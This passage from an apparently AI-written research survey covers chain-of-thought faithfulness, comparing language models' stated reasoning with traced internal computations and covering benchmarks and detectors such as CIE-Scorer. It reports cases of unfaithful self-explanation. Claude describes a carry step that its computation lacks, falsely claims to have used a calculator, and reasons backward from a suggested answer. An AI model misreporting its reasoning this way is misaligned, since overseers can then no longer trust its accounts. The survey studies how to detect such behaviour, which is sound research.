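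If a model recognises the triangle from the earlier example, removing the line 25 + 144 = 169 may hardly change the probability it assigns to "the third side is 13". The stated arrow between the two statements would then have no measured counterpart, and a test of faithfulness should detect that. But if the chain states a fact twice, removing either copy may also change nothing, because the other remains. One version of AttriCoT also removes random pairs of units, but its linear model adds up separate effects, so it can't represent cases where either unit alone is enough.

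Other experiments focus on the link from a step to the final answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, for instance by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and cut off everything after it. They then compare the model's confidence in the correct answer with its confidence after the full, correct chain:

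$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

NLDD stands for Normalized Logit Difference Decay, and $m$ is the margin between the model's raw score for the correct answer and its highest score for any other answer. NLDD is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by a per-model constant to make models comparable, but this constant cancels out of the formula.

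The experiment covered three models and 100 problems from each of three tasks. One task, PrOntoQA, requires deductions from statements about invented categories, such as "every wumpus is a zumpus". Another involves matching brackets.

| Model | NLDD on PrOntoQA | NLDD on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models answered at least 99% of the PrOntoQA problems correctly, so accuracy did not reveal these differences. DeepSeek lost most of its confidence when a step was wrong, while Gemma became more confident. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had worked out the answer in advance and that the chain was a distraction. If so, Gemma would clearly fail the definition in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), which requires information to travel from the prompt to the answer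 through the chain rather than directly.

The negative score is good evidence that Gemma's answer did not depend on the chain in the way the chain implies. The chain still had an effect, since changing it changed the model's confidence considerably. Some of the increase in confidence may have a simpler explanation. One of the published corruptions turns "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the negative sentence could push a model towards answering "False" even when "False" was already correct.

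High scores are also hard to interpret, because the corrupted chain is shorter as well as wrong. Suppose the first step of a chain calculates that Janet sells 9 eggs, and the second multiplies by $2 to get $18. If the first step is corrupted and the second is missing, the model loses confidence partly because the multiplication was never done. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with low scores, which may mean either that the step didn't matter or that the earlier steps were already enough. They suggest replacing the step and keeping the rest of the chain.

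They also report a "reasoning horizon" about 70–85% of the way through a chain, after which steps contribute little. But they define the horizon as the step with the largest average NLDD, so later steps score lower by definition. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the horizon was the last of 16 steps, so there were no later steps that could show a decline.

They also found that, on the bracket task, a linear probe could read the current nesting depth from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, even though the model got every answer wrong. Finding a concept in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model used it, which bears on the two-hop questions.

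### Predicting the results of interventions

A faithful explanation should also predict the results of interventions it doesn't mention. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to make such predictions directly. They run many interventions on a target model, then train an explainer model on the results. The explainer can start as a copy of the target or as a different model, and the target stays unchanged throughout.

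In the patching task, the target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer will change and what it will be. In the second task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

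| Target | Task | Same model, trained | Other model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing the hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

In this table, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so the result doesn't just reflect one model being better at explaining. Untrained models did very badly. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but its answer changed for 929 of the 1,395 test questions (67%).

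The third task was to describe what kinds of text activate a feature, and a judge model compared the explainers' descriptions with existing labels. For features of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. For features of Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-trained version scored 57.1, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. So a model has an advantage over unrelated models in describing its own features, but not over closely related ones.

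Li and colleagues attribute this to similar activations. As evidence, they report that the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 when they first aligned its activations with the smaller model's, but only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's features.

It's less clear that the explainers succeed by using information about what is happening inside the target. When Li and colleagues withheld the patched activation, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own patching results correctly, compared with 64.0% when it had the activation. Llama predicted only 54.1% correctly, even with the activation. Most of Qwen's advantage on this task therefore seems to come from information it already has about how a model like itself tends to answer. This still helps predict behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model can report on its computation.

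These predictions also differ from candidate inferences because they aren't derived from an explanation, so a failed prediction doesn't show that an explanation was wrong. A high score shows that the explainer can predict the effects of interventions of the kind it has trained on, but not that the reasons the model would give for an ordinary answer are true.

### Explanations of known circuits

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the right explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The programs show what each of the 163 components in the circuits does.

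The explainers are language-model agents, so these are not self-explanations. An agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it records what the component does, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and writes and runs the code. If the evidence is against the proposal, it tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues score the final explanation in three ways:

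- The agent gives each component one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for a component that combines information across positions. The label is right or wrong.
- The agent describes the component's role in words. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judge the description as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and the lower judgement counts.
- The agent states what the whole circuit does, and the same two judges mark it right or wrong.

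The judges agreed well with people on a small sample, with a kappa of 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The last column in the table below comes from a separate test in which people judged descriptions of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

| Agent's model | Labels correct | Description score (0–1) | Tasks correct | Roles correct in Llama-3-8B |
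|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

Label accuracy is a lenient measure because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers", so an agent that always gave that label would be right 44% of the time. Qwen got two-thirds of the labels right but very few of the descriptions.

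Gemini had the best description score on the small circuits, but in Llama-3-8B it correctly described the role of only one of ten components. It often mistook components whose activity merely correlated with the answer for components that caused it. Ten components is a small sample, but the drop is large enough to suggest that results on the small circuits may not carry over to models like Llama-3-8B.

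The scores also depend little on testing. Without the intervention stage, Claude's description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and GPT-5.4's only from 0.46 to 0.45. An agent can therefore write a fairly good description without testing it by intervention. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, it intervened on the model in only 15 of them and never loaded the model in 4. It still identified as many tasks correctly as their own system did.

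*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may have memorised the published explanations of well-known circuits, which can make comparisons with those explanations misleading. As a partial solution, it proposes checking whether components that an explanation groups together can be swapped for each other. In one circuit, the heads that copy a name to the output were more interchangeable with each other than with heads that have other roles.

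This is the only one of these designs that directly tests whether a component computes the function an explanation attributes to it. But Khan and colleagues choose the components in advance, so the agent doesn't have to find them. They also don't score the agent's account of how information flows between the components, so the score would not reflect an error in which an explanation describes two components correctly but reverses the direction of information flow between them.

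### Do the tests agree?

None of these experiments establishes a whole relational match on its own, because each leaves some of the parts or connections untested:

| Experiment | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Matton and colleagues | Whether stated factors affect the answer, and whether explanations omit important ones | Internal counterparts; dependences between steps |
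| Bhan and colleagues, two-hop questions | Whether a stated intermediate object is present inside the model | Whether the model uses it |
| Bhan and colleagues, classification | Whether stated concepts affect the answer from inside the model | Omissions; dependences between concepts |
| Wei and colleagues | How written steps influence later ones | Internal counterparts; whether the text states the same influences |
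| Ye and colleagues | Whether the answer depends on the written chain | Which step depends on which; internal counterparts |
| Li and colleagues | Predictions about new interventions | Whether those predictions follow from an explanation |
| Khan and colleagues | The function of each known component | The stated connections between components |

We could combine different tests of faithfulness, but the results would be hard to interpret if the tests disagreed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examine this problem with a framework called FaithMATE. They sample several chains of thought for each question, score them with one test, and train the model to prefer high-scoring chains. Then they check whether the model's scores on other tests also rise.

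The experiments apply six tests to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. Four tests edit the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler, or paraphrasing it. The first three edits should change the answer, but paraphrasing should not. The fifth test compares which words in the question influence the chain and which influence the answer. The sixth is the unlearning test that Zaman and Srivastava also used.

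Training on one of the four editing tests raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning test raised the scores on the other five in 47 of 55. Training on one editing test raised the score on another less often, in 96 of 144 cases. If the tests were unrelated, scores would presumably rise about half the time. The clearest conflict was between adding mistakes and paraphrasing. When Sun and colleagues trained models to be more sensitive to mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model that changes its answer whenever the chain changes will do well on the mistakes test and badly on the paraphrasing test.

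The tests could also agree for a reason other than faithfulness. Sun and colleagues find that most of the gains shared by several editing tests came from consistency between the chain and the answer. In one example, a model chose the right answer but its chain contained reasoning against it, and after training the chain supported the answer. A chain can be consistent with an answer and still misreport how the model reached it. Sun and colleagues claim only that their method shows how the tests relate, not that any of the tests is valid. The six tests also mostly concern the link between the chain and the answer, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether they would agree with a test of concepts or components inside the model.

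Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues found another problem with the unlearning test in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. As controls, they made models unlearn irrelevant knowledge or text with its words shuffled, and still obtained substantial faithfulness scores. Unlearning evidently disturbs a model in ways unrelated to the step being tested. Some of the gains in the unlearning score may therefore have occurred only because training made the models' answers easier to disturb.

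## Traced computations compared with the model's own account

A traced computation allows a fuller comparison than the intervention experiments because it shows several internal steps and how they connect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. For one arithmetic problem, they also asked the model how it had reached its answer.

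### Adding 36 and 59

Claude answered that 36 + 59 = 95. It then explained that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method many people learn at school.

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 differs from the model's own account. Ameisen and colleagues describe three parallel paths. One computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a "lookup table" feature for that pair of endings, which feeds into features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The third path works at a precision between these two. The model combines the estimate with the last digit to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

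The lookup feature isn't an arbitrary detour. Before a feature's threshold applies, its input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so its response to two separate numbers has the form $f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y)$. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and fires when the total is above zero. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals add up to a positive number. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so they add up to the same positive number, and the feature must also fire for at least one of them, though neither equals 5. So no such feature can detect a sum of 5 in a single step from the separate numbers, and the lookup features provide the step in between.

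To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the last-digit features disrupted the rest of that path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did the opposite. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 should have made the last digit 2, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

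The lookup feature was also active in a list of academic references, where the model predicted 1995 as the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label describes the feature correctly.

We can now set Claude's explanation beside the graph:

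| Stated step | Closest traced counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 | Lookup feature for 6 and 9, then "sum ends in 5" | Partial: the right digits, but the result is a final 5, not 15 |
| Carry the 1 | None found | None |
| Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Size estimate, "sum near 92" | Poor: the path adds approximate whole numbers, not tens digits |
| Combine the results: 95 | "Sum near 92" and "sum ends in 5" meet | Partial: two results do combine, but one is an estimate |

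The step of adding the ones comes closest to being faithful. It has its own group of features, and they compute roughly what Claude described. The carry has no counterpart, so the explanation fails the requirement that every stated cause has one. The tens step may have a counterpart, but it computes a different function. The stated dependences don't match either, because Claude's explanation makes the tens depend on the ones through the carry, while the traced paths stay separate until late in the computation. The explanation also omits the size estimate, without which the model could determine only that the answer ends in 5. The groups of features, however, don't overlap.

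The evidence against the carry is less direct than it may seem. An answer of 98 also fits Claude's stated method, because 9 + 9 produces a carry too. The size estimate may have stayed the same under the interventions partly because the experiments fix activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. A better test would swap in the lookup feature for 1 and 2. Claude's stated method would then give 83, because there is nothing to carry, while the traced method would give 93, the closest number to 92 that ends in 3.

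Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process.

### From Dallas to Austin

A more favourable case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph contains the step most people would expect, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features then combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

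Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment on film directors did not include this kind of swap.

The study reports no self-explanation for this answer. If Claude had written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, both steps and both dependences would have matched tested parts of the computation. The explanation would still have been incomplete, because the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. This omission seems minor here, since the California swap was enough to change the answer, but it would have been false for Claude to say that it answered Austin only because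 Dallas is in Texas.

### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three answers in which Claude wrote out its reasoning first:

| Problem | What Claude wrote | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation of the root | Features that compute the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator | No visible calculation, apparently a guess |
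| The same cosine, multiplied by 5, with 4 suggested as the final answer | A cosine of 0.8 | 0.8 derived from 4 and 5 |

For the square root, the step Claude wrote corresponds to a computation that produced it. Claude's claim that it used a calculator for the cosine is false regardless of the graph, because it had no calculator. The graph also suggests, less conclusively, that Claude didn't compute the cosine another way. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have done something they couldn't see, such as favouring digits that are common among cosines.

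When the prompt suggested an answer, Claude presented 0.8 as the cosine and then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In the graph for the 0.8, influence runs from the suggested 4 back to the number that would lead to it. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The model may still have done the multiplication, since it could read the 0.8 in a later pass, but the explanation is unfaithful about where the 0.8 came from. A graph distance that ignores labels would not detect this reversal, just as it did not detect the reversed triangle solution.

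Lindsey and colleagues also changed the suggested answer, which is a test that doesn't depend on reading the graph. On the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at whatever answer the prompt suggested. On the square root problem, it always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. The results are strong for these two prompts, but the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find, which someone auditing a model for hidden reasoning usually lacks.

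### Rival accounts of addition

The comparison with Claude's explanation assumes that the traced graph correctly describes the computation, but other researchers have described addition in language models quite differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, made up of a line and four circles:

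$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ places these nine values in the model's activations. To add two numbers, the model would rotate each circle as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at position 5.

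Patching the fitted helix in place of a number's activations raised the correct answer's raw score by up to 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal relevance. This control matters because a flexible enough map can make almost anything match.

In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, attention heads bring both helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$. They also note that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, and that rotation may be only one of several methods a model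 uses at once.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes how Llama3-8B does arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit. For example, one neuron that is active for 226 − 68 responds to results between 150 and 180. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers, and 91% of the most important ones fitted at least one heuristic the researchers had defined. Accuracy on the problems a heuristic covers was about 95%, and turning off all of that heuristic's neurons reduced it by 29 percentage points on average. Other heuristics presumably made up for some of the loss.

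Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain their disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues think that periodic features are only part of the mechanism. They also admit that they defined the heuristics by looking for patterns people can recognise, which is a weakness when the question is what the model computes.

The accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 implements a heuristic, but it is also periodic, since it responds once every ten numbers. Ameisen and colleagues say their paths resemble high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, but they also found features that the clock method doesn't describe well, such as those for sums starting with 9.

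The same machinery may do more than add numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, in one forward pass. The addition takes place in layer 18, on circles like those Kantamneni and Tegmark found, and the model uses the same layer for days of the week.

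The explanation "August is month 8, and 8 plus 6 is 14" would be closer to the computation here than the count through the months that a person might expect. Steering the circles changed the month the model named, which supports this account. But Goodfire enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, so the result is clearer evidence that they can control the answer than of how they normally do so.

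### The level at which words should match

A faithful explanation of how a model computes 36 + 59 should match the computation at the level of the explanation's own claims. For example, "I worked out the last digit separately from the approximate size" is a claim about two intermediate results, so the model needs parts that hold those results and affect the answer in the stated way. The explanation doesn't need to mention cosines or list 200 neurons per layer, and it doesn't matter whether the parts use circles or individual neurons.

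Claude's claim to have carried the 1 looks wrong whichever account of addition is most accurate, because none of them includes a carry, although only Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues studied Claude. The claim about two separate results fits the traced paths well, but it is less certain because many overlapping heuristics might not divide neatly into two parts.

We can make almost any explanation accurate by describing it more generally. For example, Claude's account of addition is accurate if we reduce it to "split the problem into parts and combine the results", but that description omits carrying. We should therefore choose a level of description that keeps the explanation's specific claims.

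### What attribution graphs miss

A step can be absent from an attribution graph because the model didn't perform it or because the method didn't detect it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they studied. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned rhymes in the other poems or had planned words that their features didn't capture. The same doubt applies less strongly to the missing carry, because the traced paths already explain how the model could get 95 without one.

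One source of missing steps is the replacement model. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

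Graphs also show only active features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model answers a question it should decline, researchers need to know why the default features were inactive, but a standard graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

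Features may be narrower than the concepts in an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. They also initially mislabelled several addition features, even though they could check each one on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For example, they took the lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. With that label, the graph would have seemed to contain the result of Claude's first step but not the step itself.

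Holding attention patterns fixed also hides steps. When Claude picks option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the answer came from the B in the question and little else. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain what made the model use the suggested answer in the cosine problem.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired part of this four months later. An attention head decides where to look by calculating a score for each pair of positions. Leaving out bias and error terms, the score is

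$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of feature $v_i$ at the position that is looking, $b_j$ is the activity of feature $v_j$ at the position it might look at, and $W$ belongs to the head. Each term shows how much one pair of features draws attention from the first position to the second. These terms are called query-key attributions.

For the question about the war, the method identified heads that attend to "correct answer" features. Moving those features from option B to another option changed the model's choice. For the question of whether 18 + 5 = 23, some heads check whether the 5 fits with features for numbers spaced five apart, while others detect a mismatch. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Claude calculates 23 and compares it with the stated answer. If Claude explained its "yes" by writing that it had added 18 and 5 and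 got 23, the explanation would probably be unfaithful even though the arithmetic was correct.

The repair is incomplete because attention to one position depends on the scores of all the others, and researchers still have to search by hand for important competition between positions. They also couldn't see how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured that step. The new graphs use a different kind of feature, so influence through MLPs is no longer linear and may be harder to interpret.

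### Features or neurons?

Much of this trouble comes from replacing the model's neurons with learned features, which researchers did because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that neurons describe the model's activity as sparsely as the features from one popular method, and they traced circuits using neurons as the nodes.

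In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for tangled neurons. Cammarata attributed the evidence from one older image model to flaws in the architecture and weak tools, but called the argument a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

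More detailed studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are sparse, predictable, and possible to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model activates on two inputs that have little in common, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" to the output for both.

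Neurons are useful for comparing explanations with computations mainly because they exist before anyone trains a replacement model or reads an explanation. Using them would remove one source of error and one opportunity to choose nodes that fit the explanation, but researchers would still have to group them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A written step would therefore still have to match a large group, and someone would have to decide which neurons belong to it.

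The choice of nodes also affects how researchers describe a computation. Nikankin and colleagues studied single neurons and found heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the representation of numbers and found rotation. Switching to neurons would not settle whether a model's explanation should match the heuristics or the rotation.

### How often do explanations match?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as a biased sample and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. The addition case shows that Claude can report its arithmetic inaccurately, and the square root case shows that its written reasoning can reflect its computation, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often either happens.

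Suppose researchers trace 100 prompts, understand 25 of the graphs, and find 5 unfaithful explanations among them. The rate among the readable cases is 20%, but we know nothing about the other 75, so the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 5% to 80%. The 20% estimate may be too low if readable graphs come from simple computations that are easy to explain correctly, or too high if researchers prefer to publish surprising mismatches.

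To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose the prompts before seeing any graphs and count the unreadable graphs separately. Two-digit addition would be a good place to start, because Ameisen and colleagues have already recorded how the features respond to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers could ask Claude to explain a random sample of those answers and test each claimed carry with a swap like the one that separates 83 from 93.

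A rate measured on Claude 3.5 Haiku might not apply to newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from breaking models down into components to methods that can help with safety sooner, such as monitoring a model's activations for misaligned reasoning that it doesn't write out.

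## Benchmark tests of metrics built on attribution graphs

To estimate how often explanations match computations, researchers need a score they can calculate for hundreds of explanations, and labels to check that score against. CIE-Scorer, released in May 2026, comes closest to scoring the match directly. It builds one graph from a model's internal computation and another from its written chain of thought, then measures the distance between them. Its labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark that several of the same researchers released seven months earlier.

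### How people labelled the chains

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic (Logic-QA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio).

Two experts labelled the chains in three rounds. They first worked separately, deciding whether each chain was faithful, how confident they were, and which steps were at fault. They then discussed the chains they disagreed on or felt unsure about. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any chain they couldn't agree on. Their agreement after the discussions was very high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the dataset, but this doesn't measure how often two people would choose the same label independently.

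Neither expert looked inside the models. Shen and colleagues regard the internal reasoning as unobservable and use eight signs in the text instead. Four indicate post-hoc reasoning, in which a model invents steps to justify an answer it already has. For example, it may discuss only the option it chose. The other four indicate a spurious reasoning chain, whose steps have no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24%.

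The instructions allowed for mistakes in a faithful chain, but most of the signs concern the quality of the argument. A chain may omit a step harmlessly, or contain a weak argument because it accurately reports weak reasoning. The experts called 52% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers.

In one chain in the benchmark, the model explains that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, so it never stood for "cessation of motor activity". The experts called the chain unfaithful because it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. The steps they cited contain no clear reversal, and even a real one wouldn't show how the model chose its answer. Experts judging this way are also likely to call an unfaithful explanation faithful. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 includes a carry that the traced computation lacks, but the experts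 would probably have called it faithful because it has no gaps or reversals.

### How CIE-Scorer builds and compares its graphs

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* applies the method to chains from Llama 3.1 8B. Tracing every token of a long chain would take too much memory, so CIE-Scorer first selects a few tokens in each sentence:

1. It discards the tokens that the model was most certain about.
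2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. It then measures the change in the sentence's meaning, $D^{\text{sent}}$, and in the model's predictions of what comes next, $D^{\text{traj}}$.
3. It combines these into a necessity score, $N = \lambda D^{\text{sent}} + (1-\lambda) D^{\text{traj}}$.
4. It rescales the necessity and the uncertainty $H$ to lie between 0 and 1, and ranks the tokens by $I = \tilde N (1 + \beta \tilde H)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a token with a necessity of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 0.96.

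CIE-Scorer then traces one attribution graph per sentence, working back from the last selected token and allowing only features at the selected tokens as sources. A graph neural network condenses each attribution graph into a list of numbers, which become the features of one node in the internal graph.

The external graph also has one node per sentence. To get its features, CIE-Scorer averages the model's layer-15 activations over the sentence, and a small network called an adaptor converts the average into the same format as the internal features. Both graphs get their arrows from the same rule. For a sentence $i$ and a later sentence $j$ with features $x_i$ and $x_j$, the arrow has the weight

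$$A_{ij} = [\,j = i+1\,] + \eta \max(0, \cos(x_i, x_j)),$$

where the bracket is 1 if $j$ comes directly after $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the importance of similarity. No arrow runs backwards. CIE-Scorer then rescales the arrows leaving each sentence, presumably so that they add up to 1. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.5 and that the first of three sentences has a similarity of 0.4 with the second and 0.8 with the third. Its arrows start at 1.2 and 0.4, and become 0.75 and 0.25.

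The unfaithfulness score $s$ is the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two graphs. The researchers train the graph network and the adaptor on the human labels, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-y)\,s + y \max(0,\, m - s),$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unfaithful chain and $m$ is a margin. If $m$ is 1, a faithful chain with a distance of 0.3 costs 0.3, while an unfaithful one at the same distance costs 0.7. Training therefore pulls the two graphs together for faithful chains and pushes them apart for unfaithful ones. A threshold, chosen on separate validation data, turns the distance into a verdict.

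### Checking the results

The table below gives accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall in finding unfaithful chains. The last column comes from Shen and colleagues' earlier tests of Faithful-Judge, a language model that classifies a whole chain as faithful or unfaithful.

| Dataset | CIE-Scorer: accuracy / F1 | Best rivals in the same paper: accuracy / F1 | Faithful-Judge: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
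| Logic-QA | 69.0 / 60.8 | 57.5 / 59.4 | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0 / 71.5 | 68.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 |
| AQuA | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 67.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 76.2 | 79.2 |

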